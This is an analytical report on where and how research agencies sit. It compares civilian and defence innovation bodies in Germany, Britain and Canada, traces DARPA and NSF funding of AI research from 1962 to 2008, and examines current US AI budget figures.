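By the end of April 2026, SPRIND had supported 314 projects. It did not fund the next stage of 172 of them (55%), after concluding that the hoped-for breakthrough had not happened. Cummings had told MPs to expect something similar at ARIA, where he thought perhaps a third of projects should work out brilliantly. Outside its contests, SPRIND had cut off only three projects partway through for missing milestones or breaking their contracts, and all three continued without it. Like ARPA-E, SPRIND rarely cancels a project early, and usually lets the contract finish without offering another.

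In December 2025 SPRIND surveyed 235 teams, and 162 replied. Half of those had revenue, and together the teams earned about €71 million that year. They had raised roughly €2.80 of private money for every euro of public money. These figures are encouraging, but teams that had failed were probably less likely to reply. SPRIND also picks projects it thinks will appeal to investors, so some would have raised the money anyway. The government has not calculated a return on its investment, because it thinks standard financial methods would miss benefits that take many years to appear.

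Germany's innovation agency, SPRIND, has put almost none of its money into military technology. About half of its committed funding was for energy and medicine. SPRIND has a category for military and weapons projects, but that category does not appear in the published breakdown. Two contests on stopping hostile drones together received 0.19% of the committed funding. The supervisory board reserves seats for the research, economics and finance ministries, but not for the defence ministry.

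The research institute Fraunhofer ISI and two partners finished the formal evaluation for the research ministry in December 2024. The evaluators liked SPRIND's contests and its quick early contracts for testing an idea, but criticised its subsidiaries, which they thought had become research companies with little connection to the market. They also concluded that Germany had needed a new organisation because the habits of existing ministries and funding bodies did not suit such risky work. They based this conclusion largely on interviews with people SPRIND had funded, members of its supervisory board and outside experts. Many of them had an interest in SPRIND's survival, so the evaluation is better evidence about its procedures than about the value of its results.

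The evaluators also worried that SPRIND's open remit may attract politicians who want it to adopt their own causes, and thought it essential that the agency keep control of its choices. ARIA's open mission exposes it to the same risk. An agency with one customer has a simpler reason to refuse such requests.

### How the Cyberagentur works

The Cyberagentur places "connectors" in the armed forces, the police and the intelligence services to collect research ideas. Its director, Christian Hummert, told Science|Business that the agency always addresses a need and does not fund research simply because it is excellent. Supporters of housing research in defence departments recommend this closeness to users, and SPRIND has no equivalent.

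The connectors' ideas go through workshops and scientific council discussions before the agency chooses any. Hummert contrasts this with DARPA and ARIA, which trust one talented manager with a programme. If you pick the wrong person, he said, "you failed before you started". He admits that his method is slower and costs more. The Cyberagentur then supervises projects much as DARPA does, with monthly online checks, quarterly meetings and the option of stopping work that falls behind.

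The Cyberagentur is close to the armed forces but does not necessarily do what they ask. It looks 10 to 15 years ahead, and Hummert says the armed forces' own ideas are often not feasible. The agency's host may be more useful when a project ends. Start-ups sometimes worry that the agency's veto over foreign use will deter investors, but Hummert says the prospect of a German government contract matters more to them. The veto also gives Germany a protection that Britain lacks if an ARIA-funded company moves abroad.

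The agency has also changed how its customers behave. Germany's military procurement office at first told the agency that pre-commercial procurement would be illegal, but now asks it for training in the method. A civilian agency could have offered the same training, but the procurement office would have had less reason to listen.

Germany's security research agency has few results so far. Projects normally run for five years, and Hummert expects it to take another five to reach something that works. One contest paid three teams a total of €35 million to develop mobile quantum computers. Some other projects are secret, and the teams that Science|Business contacted would not discuss their experience of the process. When the reporter pressed Hummert for a tangible result, he named Zander Labs, a start-up that makes a light headband for measuring brain activity. Hospitals are testing the headband,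 which makes the agency's first publicly cited success a possible civilian spillover.

### SPRIND's plan for a military sister

In April 2025 Germany's innovation agency, SPRIND, proposed a separate agency for military technology, with €1 billion over its first five years. Doubts about American protection had grown, and Germany had just changed its debt rules to allow far more military spending. Patrick Rose, the manager who would probably have led the new agency, explained the plan in Science|Business' *How Germany’s innovation agency wants to set up a military offshoot* (2025). He had previously worked for the US Office of Naval Research.

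Rose wanted a separate organisation to take on military projects, because he thought SPRIND could not easily accommodate the security clearances, protected computer systems and occasional complete secrecy they need. The new organisation would start as a SPRIND subsidiary so that it inherited SPRIND's legal freedoms. He also wanted it to be independent of the armed forces, because military officials do not always know what they will need.

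The proposed agency would have had a military mission but a civilian parent, which is rare. It would have tested whether SPRIND's methods work for defence under the same host. The incoming coalition promised to let SPRIND work on defence but did not commit to a new agency. Hummert questioned the need for one. Thomas Jarzombek, a Christian Democratic spokesman on research, said the Cyberagentur was already the military version of SPRIND, though he also thought competition between agencies was healthy. The armed forces also had a Cyber Innovation Hub, which works on technology closer to use. Rose replied that the new agency would fit between the two.

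The plan does not seem to have gone ahead in this form. The government's figures list no new SPRIND subsidiary in 2025, and SPRIND's spending was still almost entirely civilian in April 2026. Even a well-funded sister agency would have been held back by Germany's notoriously slow military procurement, which it could not have fixed. Rose accepted that his agency was "not going to solve the acquisition process".

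### Should dual-use research start with civilians?

Four months after Rose set out his plan, his SPRIND colleague Jano Costard (2025) argued in *Why civilian-first innovation will drive better dual-use technologies* that technology with both military and civilian applications develops faster when it begins in civilian markets. These markets are larger and more varied, and they let companies improve a product repeatedly while a military buyer might still be writing its requirements. Costard, who runs SPRIND's contests, also thinks civilian programmes attract researchers who would not work for the military.

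One of Costard's examples is GPS. The US military deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000, and accuracy improved tenfold when it stopped. Costard takes the delay as evidence against starting with the military. The delay is good evidence that military control can hold back spillovers. But GPS needed a fleet of satellites before anyone could sell a receiver, and the defence department paid for them because it had a use for them. A civilian agency might have opened the signal sooner, or never found the money to build the system.

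Commercial drones are a stronger example. Costard points out that companies selling to civilians improved them much faster than military procurement alone could have. He expects the same to happen with navigation that works without GPS, which delivery companies would want in cities and armed forces would want wherever an enemy jams the signal.

The Cyberagentur's case is strongest for technology with no civilian market. Sales to delivery companies will not lower the price of a tool that only intelligence services want, so somebody has to find out what the services need and pay for it. Hummert also says that German academics who refused the agency's money four years earlier now ask to do military research. This weakens Costard's point about recruitment, at least while the war in Ukraine continues.

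The two men disagree less than their agencies' rivalry suggests. Costard accepts that civilian technology does not reach the armed forces by itself, and that somebody has to connect two sectors that work very differently. He wants SPRIND to explore military uses, and he wants military agencies to develop civilian counterparts. His argument is mainly about where to begin. It is convincing for products that many civilians would buy, but SPRIND has so little experience with military users that nobody can tell how many of its inventions those users would adopt.

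### Canada's bureau in the defence department

Canada's defence department hosts a body that mostly coordinates other people's research. The Government of Canada's *Bureau of Research, Engineering and Advanced Leadership in Innovation and Science (BOREALIS)* explains that the country has more than 130 federal innovation programmes, which can be hard for inventors and the armed forces to navigate. BOREALIS is meant to direct these programmes towards military and security needs. Its main office is in Defence Research and Development Canada, the department's research organisation. Its customers are the Canadian Armed Forces and the Communications Security Establishment, which handles electronic intelligence.

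BOREALIS is also setting up secure workspaces where companies, academics and officials can develop and test sensitive technology together. These could give civilian researchers a place to do classified work, which they often lack. The defence minister has opened the first of these hubs, for quantum technology, and announced the bureau's first project, but these are only early steps.

This plan seems unlikely to give Canada a DARPA. The government describes partnerships, simpler access and better alignment of programmes, but does not mention programme managers with DARPA's discretion, or special powers to hire and sign contracts. "Faster delivery" is also a much vaguer goal than DARPA's technical targets. Canada could add all this later, but BOREALIS would then need authority over money that other departments now control.

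Canada also lacks some of the conditions that helped DARPA, including a large military customer. A company with a successful prototype may therefore need to sell it to the United States or Europe to recover its costs. BOREALIS can help the company meet Canadian buyers, but it cannot increase the size of their orders.

In Canada, a defence office gathers the military's needs, while civilian organisations still do part of the security research. The National Research Council of Canada, which is unrelated to the American council of the same name, runs its own defence programmes from 2026. BOREALIS also points inventors to the council's support for small firms and to grants from the civilian research agencies. If the armed forces adopt the council's results as readily as those from the defence department's own laboratories, that would be good evidence that research can stay close to its military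 customer without being housed in the defence department. To find out, Canada would have to record from the beginning who adopts which results.

### Few agencies and different customers

These agencies are too young to judge. The British MPs expected research of this kind to take 10 to 15 years, which would mean waiting until at least 2033 to judge ARIA. Hummert estimated that the Cyberagentur's earliest projects would produce working results in about 2030.

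Four agencies are too few to show whether the host matters. Suppose that in 2035 an auditor ranks the civilian agencies, ARIA and SPRIND, against the defence ones, the Cyberagentur and BOREALIS. If the ranking were pure luck, the two defence agencies would still have a one in six chance of taking the top two places, because there are six possible pairs. The auditor would also have to decide how to compare a new treatment for depression with a tool for decrypting messages.

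Differences in military demand would complicate the ranking further. Russia's invasion of Ukraine made European governments much keener to spend on defence, and Hummert believes he could get as much money as he wanted from the military budget. He prefers to grow the agency slowly because he thinks good ideas are scarcer than money and it could not closely supervise many more projects. A defence agency that started in a quieter decade would have faced weaker military demand, and its record might look worse for that reason alone.

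Procurement differs just as much between the countries. If German soldiers never receive a Cyberagentur prototype, the procurement office may be at fault, in which case moving the agency to another ministry would not help. An American service with a larger budget might have bought the same prototype. A lower adoption rate in Germany than in the United States would therefore reflect how the two countries buy equipment more than where they house research.

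Germany could run a better test within its borders. Both of its agencies have held competitions on drones, with SPRIND looking for ways to stop them and the Cyberagentur focusing on drone swarms. The government could give both agencies the same problem and budget, then record which results the police and armed forces were still using five years later.

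## A case history: how DARPA and the NSF funded AI, 1962 to 2008

DARPA paid for most US research on artificial intelligence (AI) from the 1960s to the 1990s. It stayed in the defence department throughout, but its officials repeatedly changed how they chose researchers, how closely they supervised them and how soon they expected useful results. The history of AI therefore shows that one department can fund and manage the same field in very different ways.

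### Licklider and the three centres

Private money helped start the field. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for a summer workshop at Dartmouth in 1956, and researchers from IBM and Bell Laboratories helped plan it. But in about 1960 an internal IBM report argued against broad support for AI, according to the National Research Council. The Air Force had already paid for nearly all the work on the Logic Theorist, a program that proved mathematical theorems and that many people regard as the first successful AI program.

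AI research grew much larger after 1962, when ARPA opened its Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO). Its first head, J. C. R. Licklider, was a psychologist who wanted computers to help people think. He argued that the armed forces needed AI for command and control, the systems that help commanders follow a battle and give orders. He interpreted this need very broadly and funded research on theorem proving, language and pattern recognition. Most of the money went to MIT, Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon University. At MIT, Project MAC spent about a third of its $2.3 million a year on AI, with few specific objectives.

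Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), which DARPA commissioned but stopped funding before it was finished, describes how little ARPA asked in return for its money. Allen Newell, who led AI research at Carnegie Mellon, recalled that his group told ARPA only in general terms what it planned to do, and that once the money arrived, "we did what we thought was right with it". Licklider helped a former MIT colleague develop the proposal for Project MAC, apparently reviewed it alone, and later returned to MIT to run the project. Most science agencies today would not allow this, but Roland and Shiman found little criticism of it among computer scientists, including those outside the favoured group.

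Licklider chose people and then mostly left them alone, which is not the ARPA model as Azoulay and colleagues define it. His researchers had more freedom than an ordinary NSF grant would have given them. A defence department can evidently give researchers a lot of freedom if it has enough money and faces little scrutiny.

Military relevance helped AI at this stage, mainly by giving researchers access to budgets that no civilian agency could match. The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM) that military agencies supplied about 80% of federal research and development money in the 1950s. The NSF had no computing directorate in the 1950s or 1960s. It helped universities get computers but made few grants for computing research. Haigh sees the founders of AI as "brilliant boondogglers" who diverted a small part of Cold War spending to their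 own interests. One of them, Marvin Minsky of MIT, thought defence money interfered less with his ideas than money from the commerce or education departments would have.

The disadvantage was that a few laboratories dominated the field. Roland and Shiman warn that generous support for a handful of centres can leave other universities short of money and let one set of ideas crowd out the rest.

### Heilmeier and the demand for results

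The pressure on AI researchers grew in 1969, when Larry Roberts took over IPTO and gave AI its own formal programme and budget line, which made the work easier for others to examine. Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment the same year, but ARPA did not disqualify any of its projects under the new test of military relevance, so the law's effect on AI was indirect. Roberts recalled extra paperwork and a need to support more development work alongside the research. His office also began to justify the budget to Congress by emphasising possible uses of AI rather than theory. The National Research Council found that funding for MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon barely fell, but that DARPA wanted more reports and more tangible results.

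George Heilmeier, who ran DARPA from 1975 to 1977, pushed the agency much further towards product development, a shift that Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface* traces to his predecessor, Stephen Lukasik. Heilmeier insisted on reading every funding order before he signed it, and he wanted to know what each project would deliver and when. He mocked DARPA as "NSF West" because he thought it was doing the job of the science foundation on the other side of the Potomac.

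Heilmeier told DARPA (2007) in an interview that AI researchers had expected money without writing proper proposals or progress reports. He gave them two military problems: identifying Morse code operators from the way they tapped the key, and picking out submarines from the wavy lines that sonar recorders printed on paper. He said university teams did reasonably well at both, and in return DARPA went on funding their basic research. Heilmeier gave this account thirty years later, and he had an obvious interest in presenting the outcome as a fair bargain.

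Licklider, who had returned to run IPTO, was much less happy. In April 1975 he emailed the researchers he funded to warn them about the new direction. Heilmeier wanted NSF or another agency to take over the basic research or at least pay more of its cost. People at ARPA guessed that the agency supplied about three quarters of the field's money, and thought this unhealthy. Licklider had tried to explain that time-sharing and several standard programming techniques had come partly from AI research, but found that Pentagon officials wanted to see intelligent weapons. The researchers drafted a reply to such doubts, *A Look up the Road to AI* (1975), which traced links between their work and military uses. Licklider left that summer.

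In the early 1970s IPTO spent about 60% of its money on basic research and 40% on applied research. Roland and Shiman report that these proportions had roughly reversed by the end of the decade. Heilmeier's questions were reasonable for a defence agency to ask after more than ten years of funding, but he wanted to know what AI could do immediately, and the research could take decades to produce something useful.

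### The speech understanding programme

In 1971 Roberts started a programme to build computers that could understand continuous speech. Existing systems could recognise a few hundred words at most, and only if the speaker paused between them. A National Academy of Sciences committee had advised against the attempt, so a funder that relied on outside experts might not have funded it. Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to continue for another five.

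Roberts wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words spoken by anyone. His advisers, including Newell and Licklider, persuaded him to aim for 1,000 words on a restricted subject. Carnegie Mellon's best system, Harpy, was ready in September 1976. Raj Reddy, who led the Carnegie Mellon team, compared it with the target in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*:

| | Target set in 1971 | Harpy in 1976 |
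|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1,000 words | 1,011 words |
| Errors in understanding the meaning | Under 10% | 5% |
| Computing needed for each second of speech | About 300 million instructions | About a tenth of the target |

Reddy called it one of the few five-year predictions in AI that had come true "on time and within budget". DARPA nevertheless ended the programme without funding the second five years. The planners had not decided in advance exactly how to test the systems, and some researchers and DARPA managers concluded that the programme had missed its objectives. Harpy could also recognise only sentences that fitted a restricted grammar, which made it much less useful than one might expect from its 1,000-word vocabulary. Licklider thought the programme had met its main goals but had not produced a demonstration impressive enough to save it.

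The most important result came from another Carnegie Mellon system, James Baker's Dragon, which treated speech recognition as a statistical problem. It used a hidden Markov model, in which a sequence of unseen states, such as the words and sounds a speaker intends, produces the sounds that a microphone records. The computer works out which sequence was most likely. Dragon got 51% of sentences wrong, against 69% for Hearsay-I, the university's earlier system, but ran five to ten times more slowly. Most AI researchers were instead trying to give computers explicit knowledge of grammar and meaning. Mathematicians at the Institute for Defense Analyses had helped to develop the theory behind Baker's method.

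Baker and his wife Janet continued this work at IBM, then founded Dragon Systems in 1982. DARPA had returned to large-scale speech research by 1984, and it gave the company the first of several contracts in 1986. In 1997 Dragon released a program that let people dictate to an ordinary computer at a natural pace, using a vocabulary of 23,000 words. Harpy's main technique, beam search, keeps only the most promising interpretations of what someone has said at each step. Huang, Baker and Reddy (2014), in *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, say it was the most widely used search method in the field for decades. Two of these three helped to build the early systems, but the National Research Council also traces Dragon's product directly to the 1971 programme.

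The successful product came twenty-six years after the programme began. An evaluation in 1976 could not have predicted it, and the cancellation looks like a mistake in hindsight. But military relevance was only partly to blame, since a civilian agency with a five-year deadline and a vaguely defined test could have made the same decision. DARPA learned from the dispute, and in the 1980s it agreed the tests with researchers beforehand and compared their systems every year. This helped good methods spread quickly, though critics thought the annual contests also discouraged people from trying anything very different.

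### Was there an AI winter in the 1970s?

Popular histories describe 1974 to 1980 as the first "AI winter", when governments lost faith in the field and stopped paying for it. They usually begin with a 1973 report to Britain's Science Research Council by James Lighthill, an applied mathematician who was very sceptical of AI and especially of robotics. The Pentagon set up its own review soon afterwards, and DARPA then moved money away from robotics. This hurt the Stanford Research Institute, which had built the robot Shakey.

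Haigh argues that the field as a whole did not shrink. Membership of the AI special interest group in the main American society for computer scientists rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978, the supposed depth of the winter. The society grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. Books also mentioned artificial intelligence more often as the decade went on. Haigh suspects that cuts at a few famous laboratories have distorted the history because people from those laboratories wrote most of the memoirs and gave most of the keynote speeches.

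Haigh's evidence counts against a general collapse, but it measures interest in the field more than funding, because a programmer could join the group without a research grant. Federal funding for mathematics and computer science did stagnate. Roland and Shiman note that, after inflation, it did not return to its 1967 level until 1983. Both accounts can be true if a growing number of people were competing for a fairly static budget while DARPA asked more of the laboratories it had once left alone. Haigh accepts that those laboratories may have suffered.

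By the late 1970s AI research was no longer confined to three universities, so DARPA could cause difficulties for its favourite laboratories without stopping the field. Haigh does think there was a real AI winter in the late 1980s, after DARPA had greatly increased its spending.

### Strategic Computing

In 1983 DARPA announced Strategic Computing, a ten-year programme to develop "machine intelligence". Robert Kahn, the head of IPTO, wanted to advance computer chips, new types of computer and AI software together, so that progress in each would help the others. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, thought Congress and the armed forces would want to see specific uses. He also appealed to fears that Japan, which had its own advanced computing programme, would overtake the United States.

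Clinton Kelly, a DARPA manager, helped define three military applications. According to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot’s Associate, and Battle Management*, he looked for uses that Kahn's technology might make possible and that would interest the armed services. The Air Force would get an electronic assistant for pilots, the Army a self-driving vehicle, and the Navy a system to help manage battles.

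Roland and Shiman obtained accounts showing that the programme cost almost exactly $1 billion. About 60% of the money went to industry, a large change from the university grants of the 1960s. More than 20 of the 30 main contractors for software and AI were established defence companies. DARPA's informal way of finding researchers had also ended, partly because of new contracting laws. Good Science Project describes a rule that made agencies advertise any purchase above $10,000 and wait thirty days before negotiating. These laws applied to civilian agencies too, so being housed in the defence department did not cause this loss of flexibility.

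The results fell well short of the plan. Martin Marietta, a defence company, built the Army's vehicle. *The Autonomous land vehicle (ALV) preliminary road-following demonstration*, by the company's engineers Lowrie, Thomas and colleagues (1985), describes the cameras and software that let the vehicle follow a road that May. Following a road was still far from driving across a battlefield. The National Research Council reports that contractors struggled to meet the programme's high-profile milestones, either because the AI did not work well enough or because they could not fit it into larger systems. By the late 1980s DARPA realised it would achieve neither the three applications nor Kahn's broader aim. It shifted towards very fast computers for scientific calculations and gradually dropped the original goal.

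The programme did help to pay for computers that split a problem among many processors, and for the revival of speech research. In 1990 and 1991 the armed forces used DART, an AI planning tool DARPA had developed, to organise the movement of troops and supplies for the Gulf War. A former head of DARPA reportedly said that DART alone had justified everything the agency had ever spent on AI. The National Research Council repeats this remark without a calculation to support it, so it is better evidence that DART was useful than that AI had repaid its cost.

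Roland and Shiman conclude that Strategic Computing failed as a coordinated plan but probably spent its money at least as well as most government research programmes. In *Computer technology*, a review of their book in Issues in Science and Technology, John Alic also thought it misleading to call the programme a failure, because complex technologies take so long to mature. But he saw few civilian spillovers by 2003. Thinking Machines, which made the programme's best-known parallel computers, sold 90% of them to federal agencies or defence contractors, but the customers DARPA provided were not enough to save it from bankruptcy.

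Military relevance persuaded Congress to provide a billion dollars, which basic research in AI would have been very unlikely to attract. But to win that money, DARPA promised machines that nobody knew how to build. The promises also encouraged investors to put money into expert systems (programs that apply rules collected from human specialists) and into expensive computers designed to run them. Cheaper general-purpose machines soon destroyed the market for these computers, and many customers found that expert systems failed whenever a problem fell slightly outside their rules.

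### What NSF and other agencies supported

The National Research Council gives figures for AI funding by agency between 1984 and 1988, when Strategic Computing was growing fast:

| Funder and type of research | 1984, $ million | 1988, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA, basic | 21.6 (49%) | 36 (42%) |
| Other defence, basic | 10.5 (24%) | 15 (17%) |
| Civilian agencies, basic | 12 (27%) | 35 (41%) |
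| DARPA, applied | 56 (91%) | 151 (80%) |
| Other defence, applied | 0.5 (1%) | 27 (14%) |
| Civilian agencies, applied | 5 (8%) | 10 (5%) |

DARPA provided 73% of federal funding for basic and applied AI research in 1984 and 68% in 1988. NSF and other civilian agencies, such as NASA and NIH, together supplied only 16% in each year. The figures do not separate NSF from the other civilian agencies, but its own share must have been smaller than 16%.

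Civilian agencies mattered much more in basic research, where their funding almost tripled in four years. Heilmeier had wanted other agencies to fund more of this research, and by 1988 they were spending nearly as much on it as DARPA. NSF had taken over several of the defence department's basic research programmes in computer science after the Mansfield Amendment. NASA gave the first grant for DENDRAL, an early expert system that worked out the structure of chemicals, because it hoped to analyse samples on other planets. DARPA began funding DENDRAL later.

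The most important work outside DARPA's main interests was on neural networks. These programs, loosely inspired by the brain, learn from examples by adjusting the connections between many simple units. Most leading researchers at ARPA's three centres preferred to program computers with explicit symbols and rules. In 1969 Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert published a book on the limits of simple neural networks, and one historian whom Roland and Shiman cite thinks it almost stopped American research on them. ARPA's money had helped to make Minsky's laboratory influential, but early neural networks had technical limits that might have slowed work on them under any funder.

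Interest revived in the 1980s, particularly around a group at the University of California, San Diego. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a method for training networks with several layers that is still central to AI. In *How Universities Shaped Artificial Intelligence to Support National Defense*, Pyati credits the defence department, NIH and NSF with supporting the discoveries of Rumelhart, Hinton and their colleague James McClelland, but gives no figures for each agency. Pyati works for an association of research universities, which has an interest in stressing the value of federal grants.

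Both NSF and the military funded neural networks. The Navy paid for the perceptron, the best-known early neural network, in the 1950s, and the 1986 paper on backpropagation acknowledges funding from the Office of Naval Research and a private foundation. NSF was one of several funders that sustained alternatives to DARPA's approach, and another was inside the defence department. This supports Project Hindsight's advice that every field should have more than one source of money. It gives less support to the idea that only a civilian agency will fund research with no immediate military use.

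### Tether and the Grand Challenges

DARPA began cutting its basic research in computing before Tony Tether became director in 2001. Its budget for information sciences, which included basic work on AI, fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996. Researchers still had considerable discretion in the 1990s. They lost much of it under Tether's go/no-go reviews, because DARPA ended projects that missed a milestone, according to Azoulay and colleagues.

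The halving of universities' share of DARPA's money severely affected computer science. By DARPA's own figures, its funding for the whole field rose from $546 million in 2001 to $583 million in 2004, while the amount for universities fell from $214 million to $123 million. Academics complained that they could not promise a breakthrough on a fixed schedule, and more of them turned to the NSF. A defence contractor with a large staff could cope with a cancelled project more easily than a professor who had promised students several years of support.

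Tether still funded ambitious AI research. One large programme, Personalized Assistant that Learns, aimed to build software that could help military staff organise their work. It led to Siri, the voice assistant that Apple bought in 2010.

He also organised the Grand Challenges, a series of races for self-driving vehicles. Congress had set a goal in 2000 that a third of the armed forces' ground combat vehicles should operate without a crew by 2015, and DARPA hoped that a prize would attract people who did not normally work for the military. In the first race, in March 2004, DARPA offered $1 million to the fastest team to complete a 142-mile course through the Mojave Desert. No vehicle got much further than seven miles. Eighteen months later five vehicles finished a similar course, and a team from Stanford won $2 million. The third race, in November 2007, required vehicles to obey traffic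 rules among other cars in a mock town. Six vehicles finished, and Carnegie Mellon won.

A prize let DARPA set a demanding target without choosing the method or supervising the work. DARPA could offer such a small sum because the teams found sponsors and volunteers, and because it could rely on decades of earlier research. Stanford and Carnegie Mellon had been two of Licklider's favourite laboratories in the 1960s, and Carnegie Mellon had worked on self-driving vehicles under Strategic Computing. The races would probably have achieved much less without that earlier long-term funding.

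Military relevance helped in this case by giving DARPA a reason to set a clear, difficult problem that civilian researchers also wanted to solve. But the armed forces were slow to benefit. Google hired several of the leading engineers and started its self-driving car project in 2009, while the military fell far short of its 2015 goal.

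## Budget and programme documents: who funds and directs AI research now

DARPA supplied 68% of federal money for AI research in 1988. In 2025 it supplied about 14% and civilian agencies about two thirds, according to estimates in the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), the White House's yearly count of spending on computing research. The 1988 and 2025 figures may be based on different definitions of AI research, and the shares depend heavily on the definition used.

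The American fiscal year 2027 began on 1 October, but Congress has not yet settled its budgets. In September it extended 2026 funding levels until 11 December, as Harvard's *Congress Extends Government Funding Through December 11* (2026) explains. Every figure for 2027 is therefore the president's request, and Congress has often ignored such requests in recent years.

| $ million | 2025 | 2026, enacted | 2027, requested |
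|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA, total | 4,409 | 4,322, plus 467 from a one-off law | 5,039 |
| All defence basic research | 2,683 | 2,352, plus 50 from the same law | 2,145 |
| Army research lines labelled AI | 52 | 68 | 0 |
| Pentagon "Sovereign AI Infrastructure" | 0 | 0 | 46,000 |
| NSF, total | About 9,060 | 8,750 | 3,963 |

The first three rows come from the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), which lists every line in the defence research budget. The request would give DARPA 17% more than its regular budget for 2026. Basic research across the department would fall to 20% below its 2025 level. DARPA's own basic research would grow, so the cuts would fall on other parts of the department, especially the Army.

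The Army's budget also shows why it is important to distinguish requests from enacted sums. Chris Manning, who oversees the Army's research, told senators in May that its 2027 request for science and technology was about 11% higher than its 2026 request, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities* (2026). But Congress had given the Army much more than it requested for 2026, so the new request is 27% below that year's regular budget.

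The Army has requested no money for 2027 under its three budget lines for AI and machine learning research, though it may have moved some of the work to other lines. Manning said that the Army wanted to take advantage of heavy commercial investment in fields such as autonomy, so it seems to be leaving part of this research to companies.

### The Pentagon's request for computing

The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) requests $46 billion for Sovereign AI Infrastructure, more than nine times DARPA's whole request. None of it is for research; $33.7 billion is for procurement and $12.3 billion for operations. The department has been buying AI processors in separate, poorly connected batches. It now wants government-owned computing centres, some extra contractor-run capacity, and small portable units for use near the fighting. Defence Blog, a military news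 site, reports $4.2 billion because it covers just one of the request's three budget lines.

The department will probably not get this money soon. It put the whole sum in a proposed reconciliation bill, a type of budget bill the Senate can pass by a simple majority. In June, senior Republican senator Mitch McConnell said it was safe to conclude there would be no such bill, and his colleague Susan Collins agreed, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY27 Appropriations More Delays Expected*.

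The same proposal includes $2.9 billion for AI that does count as research and development. Of this, $2.4 billion is for "AI-Enabled Deterrence", whose details are secret. The other $500 million is for projects to speed up the use of AI across the department, for example in intelligence reports and equipment maintenance. Both sums fall under the budget codes for prototypes and system development, well beyond the stages DARPA usually funds.

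The department has asked for more than twice its regular research budget for 2026, but much of the increase would pay for things that few people would call research. The research budget includes $53.6 billion for drones, of which $16.9 billion would be spent on buying them. Another $40.6 billion would support industrial suppliers, more than half of it for critical minerals.

### Why AI totals are hard to compare

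DARPA's budget no longer has a line that an outsider could recognise as AI research. In 2026 the agency replaced headings such as "Information & Communications Technology" with ones that describe military purposes, such as "Warfighting Performance". Outsiders have to estimate its AI spending from what it reports to the National Science and Technology Council.

The council collects two figures from each agency. One is for programmes whose main subject is AI. The other is for the part of programmes on other subjects, such as robotics or medical data, that the agency thinks contributes to AI. Adding them gives these totals:

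| $ million | Mainly AI, 2025 | AI within other subjects, 2025 | Total, 2025 | Total requested for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA | 324 | 0 | 324 | 242 |
| Rest of the defence department | 430 | 101 | 531 | 394 |
| NSF | 549 | 341 | 890 | 517 |
| Energy department | 481 | 165 | 646 | 531 |
| National Institutes of Health | 289 | 976 | 1,265 | 748 |
| All agencies | 2,357 | 1,834 | 4,191 | 2,823 |

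The ranking depends on which programmes are counted. The defence department spent $754 million in 2025 on programmes that are mainly about AI, much more than NSF. When the other programmes are included, NSF spent slightly more than the defence department, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) spent more than either. Much of NIH's total probably went to medical research that uses AI rather than research into how to build better AI.

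*Super Intelligence*, on NSF's website, puts the agency's investment at over $700 million a year, between the council's narrow and broad figures. None of the three figures is necessarily wrong, because a grant to a chemist who uses machine learning to search for new materials could reasonably count as AI research or as chemistry.

DARPA reported spending nothing on AI within research on other subjects, which is the hardest figure to believe. In 2024 one of its officials said that about 70% of its programmes used AI, machine learning or autonomy in some form, according to ASDNews' *DARPA Aims to Develop AI, Autonomy Applications Warfighters Can Trust* (2024). If those programmes accounted for 70% of DARPA's budget, they would have cost about $3.1 billion in 2025, almost ten times what the agency reported as AI research. Counting all of that money would exaggerate its AI research, since a programme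 on aircraft may use AI only to steer. The true figure is somewhere between the two, and DARPA may be a much larger funder of AI than its 14% share suggests.

Secret programmes add to the uncertainty. The office that runs IARPA takes part in the council's work, but the council's tables do not list it. The regular 2026 total for defence research includes $31.6 billion for classified programmes, which the budget does not describe.

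The council's figures for 2026 were also out of date when it published them in May 2026. They come from the president's request a year earlier, although Congress had already passed most of the 2026 budgets. The $517 million for NSF is based on a proposal to cut the agency's budget by more than half, which Congress did not do.

Comparisons over time will also become harder. In September 2026 an executive order directed agencies to use the term "super intelligence", and NSF now applies it even to research it has funded since the early 1960s. Researchers normally use the term for hypothetical AI far more capable than any human, but NSF uses it for the same work it used to call artificial intelligence. Anyone searching NSF documents for the old term may therefore miss some of the newer spending.

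### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, the White House's main programme for using AI in science, is based in a civilian department, the Department of Energy. President Trump launched it in November 2025. The department owns some of the world's fastest supercomputers. It also owns the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, so it can handle secret work without being part of the Pentagon.

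The mission is difficult to put in a budget table because it began without a defined budget. Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that in July 2026 the government pledged $5 billion for AI in science. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told a House committee that the money would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies. He also expected total federal research funding to fall in 2027. The pledge therefore largely directs how agencies use their existing budgets, and other research may lose money as a result.

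NSF joined the mission on the day of the hearing. *Statement from NSF Chief of Staff Brian Stone* said the agency could contribute AI research, computing, data and training for scientists. NSF had funded these for decades, but another department now leads the government's most prominent effort to use them. *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* (Widder, 2026) counts this among several signs that NSF has lost standing within the government.

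### The pressure on NSF

The White House has twice asked Congress to cut NSF by more than half, including a proposed cut of 57% for 2026. The House committee in charge of NSF's budget proposed $7.0 billion and the Senate's version provided $9.0 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*. In January Congress settled on $8.75 billion, a cut of about 3%. The House passed the bill by 397 votes to 28 and the Senate by 82 to 15, as Insight Into Academia's *Congress Pushes Back on Trump’s Science Cuts, Offering Stability for University Research* reported.

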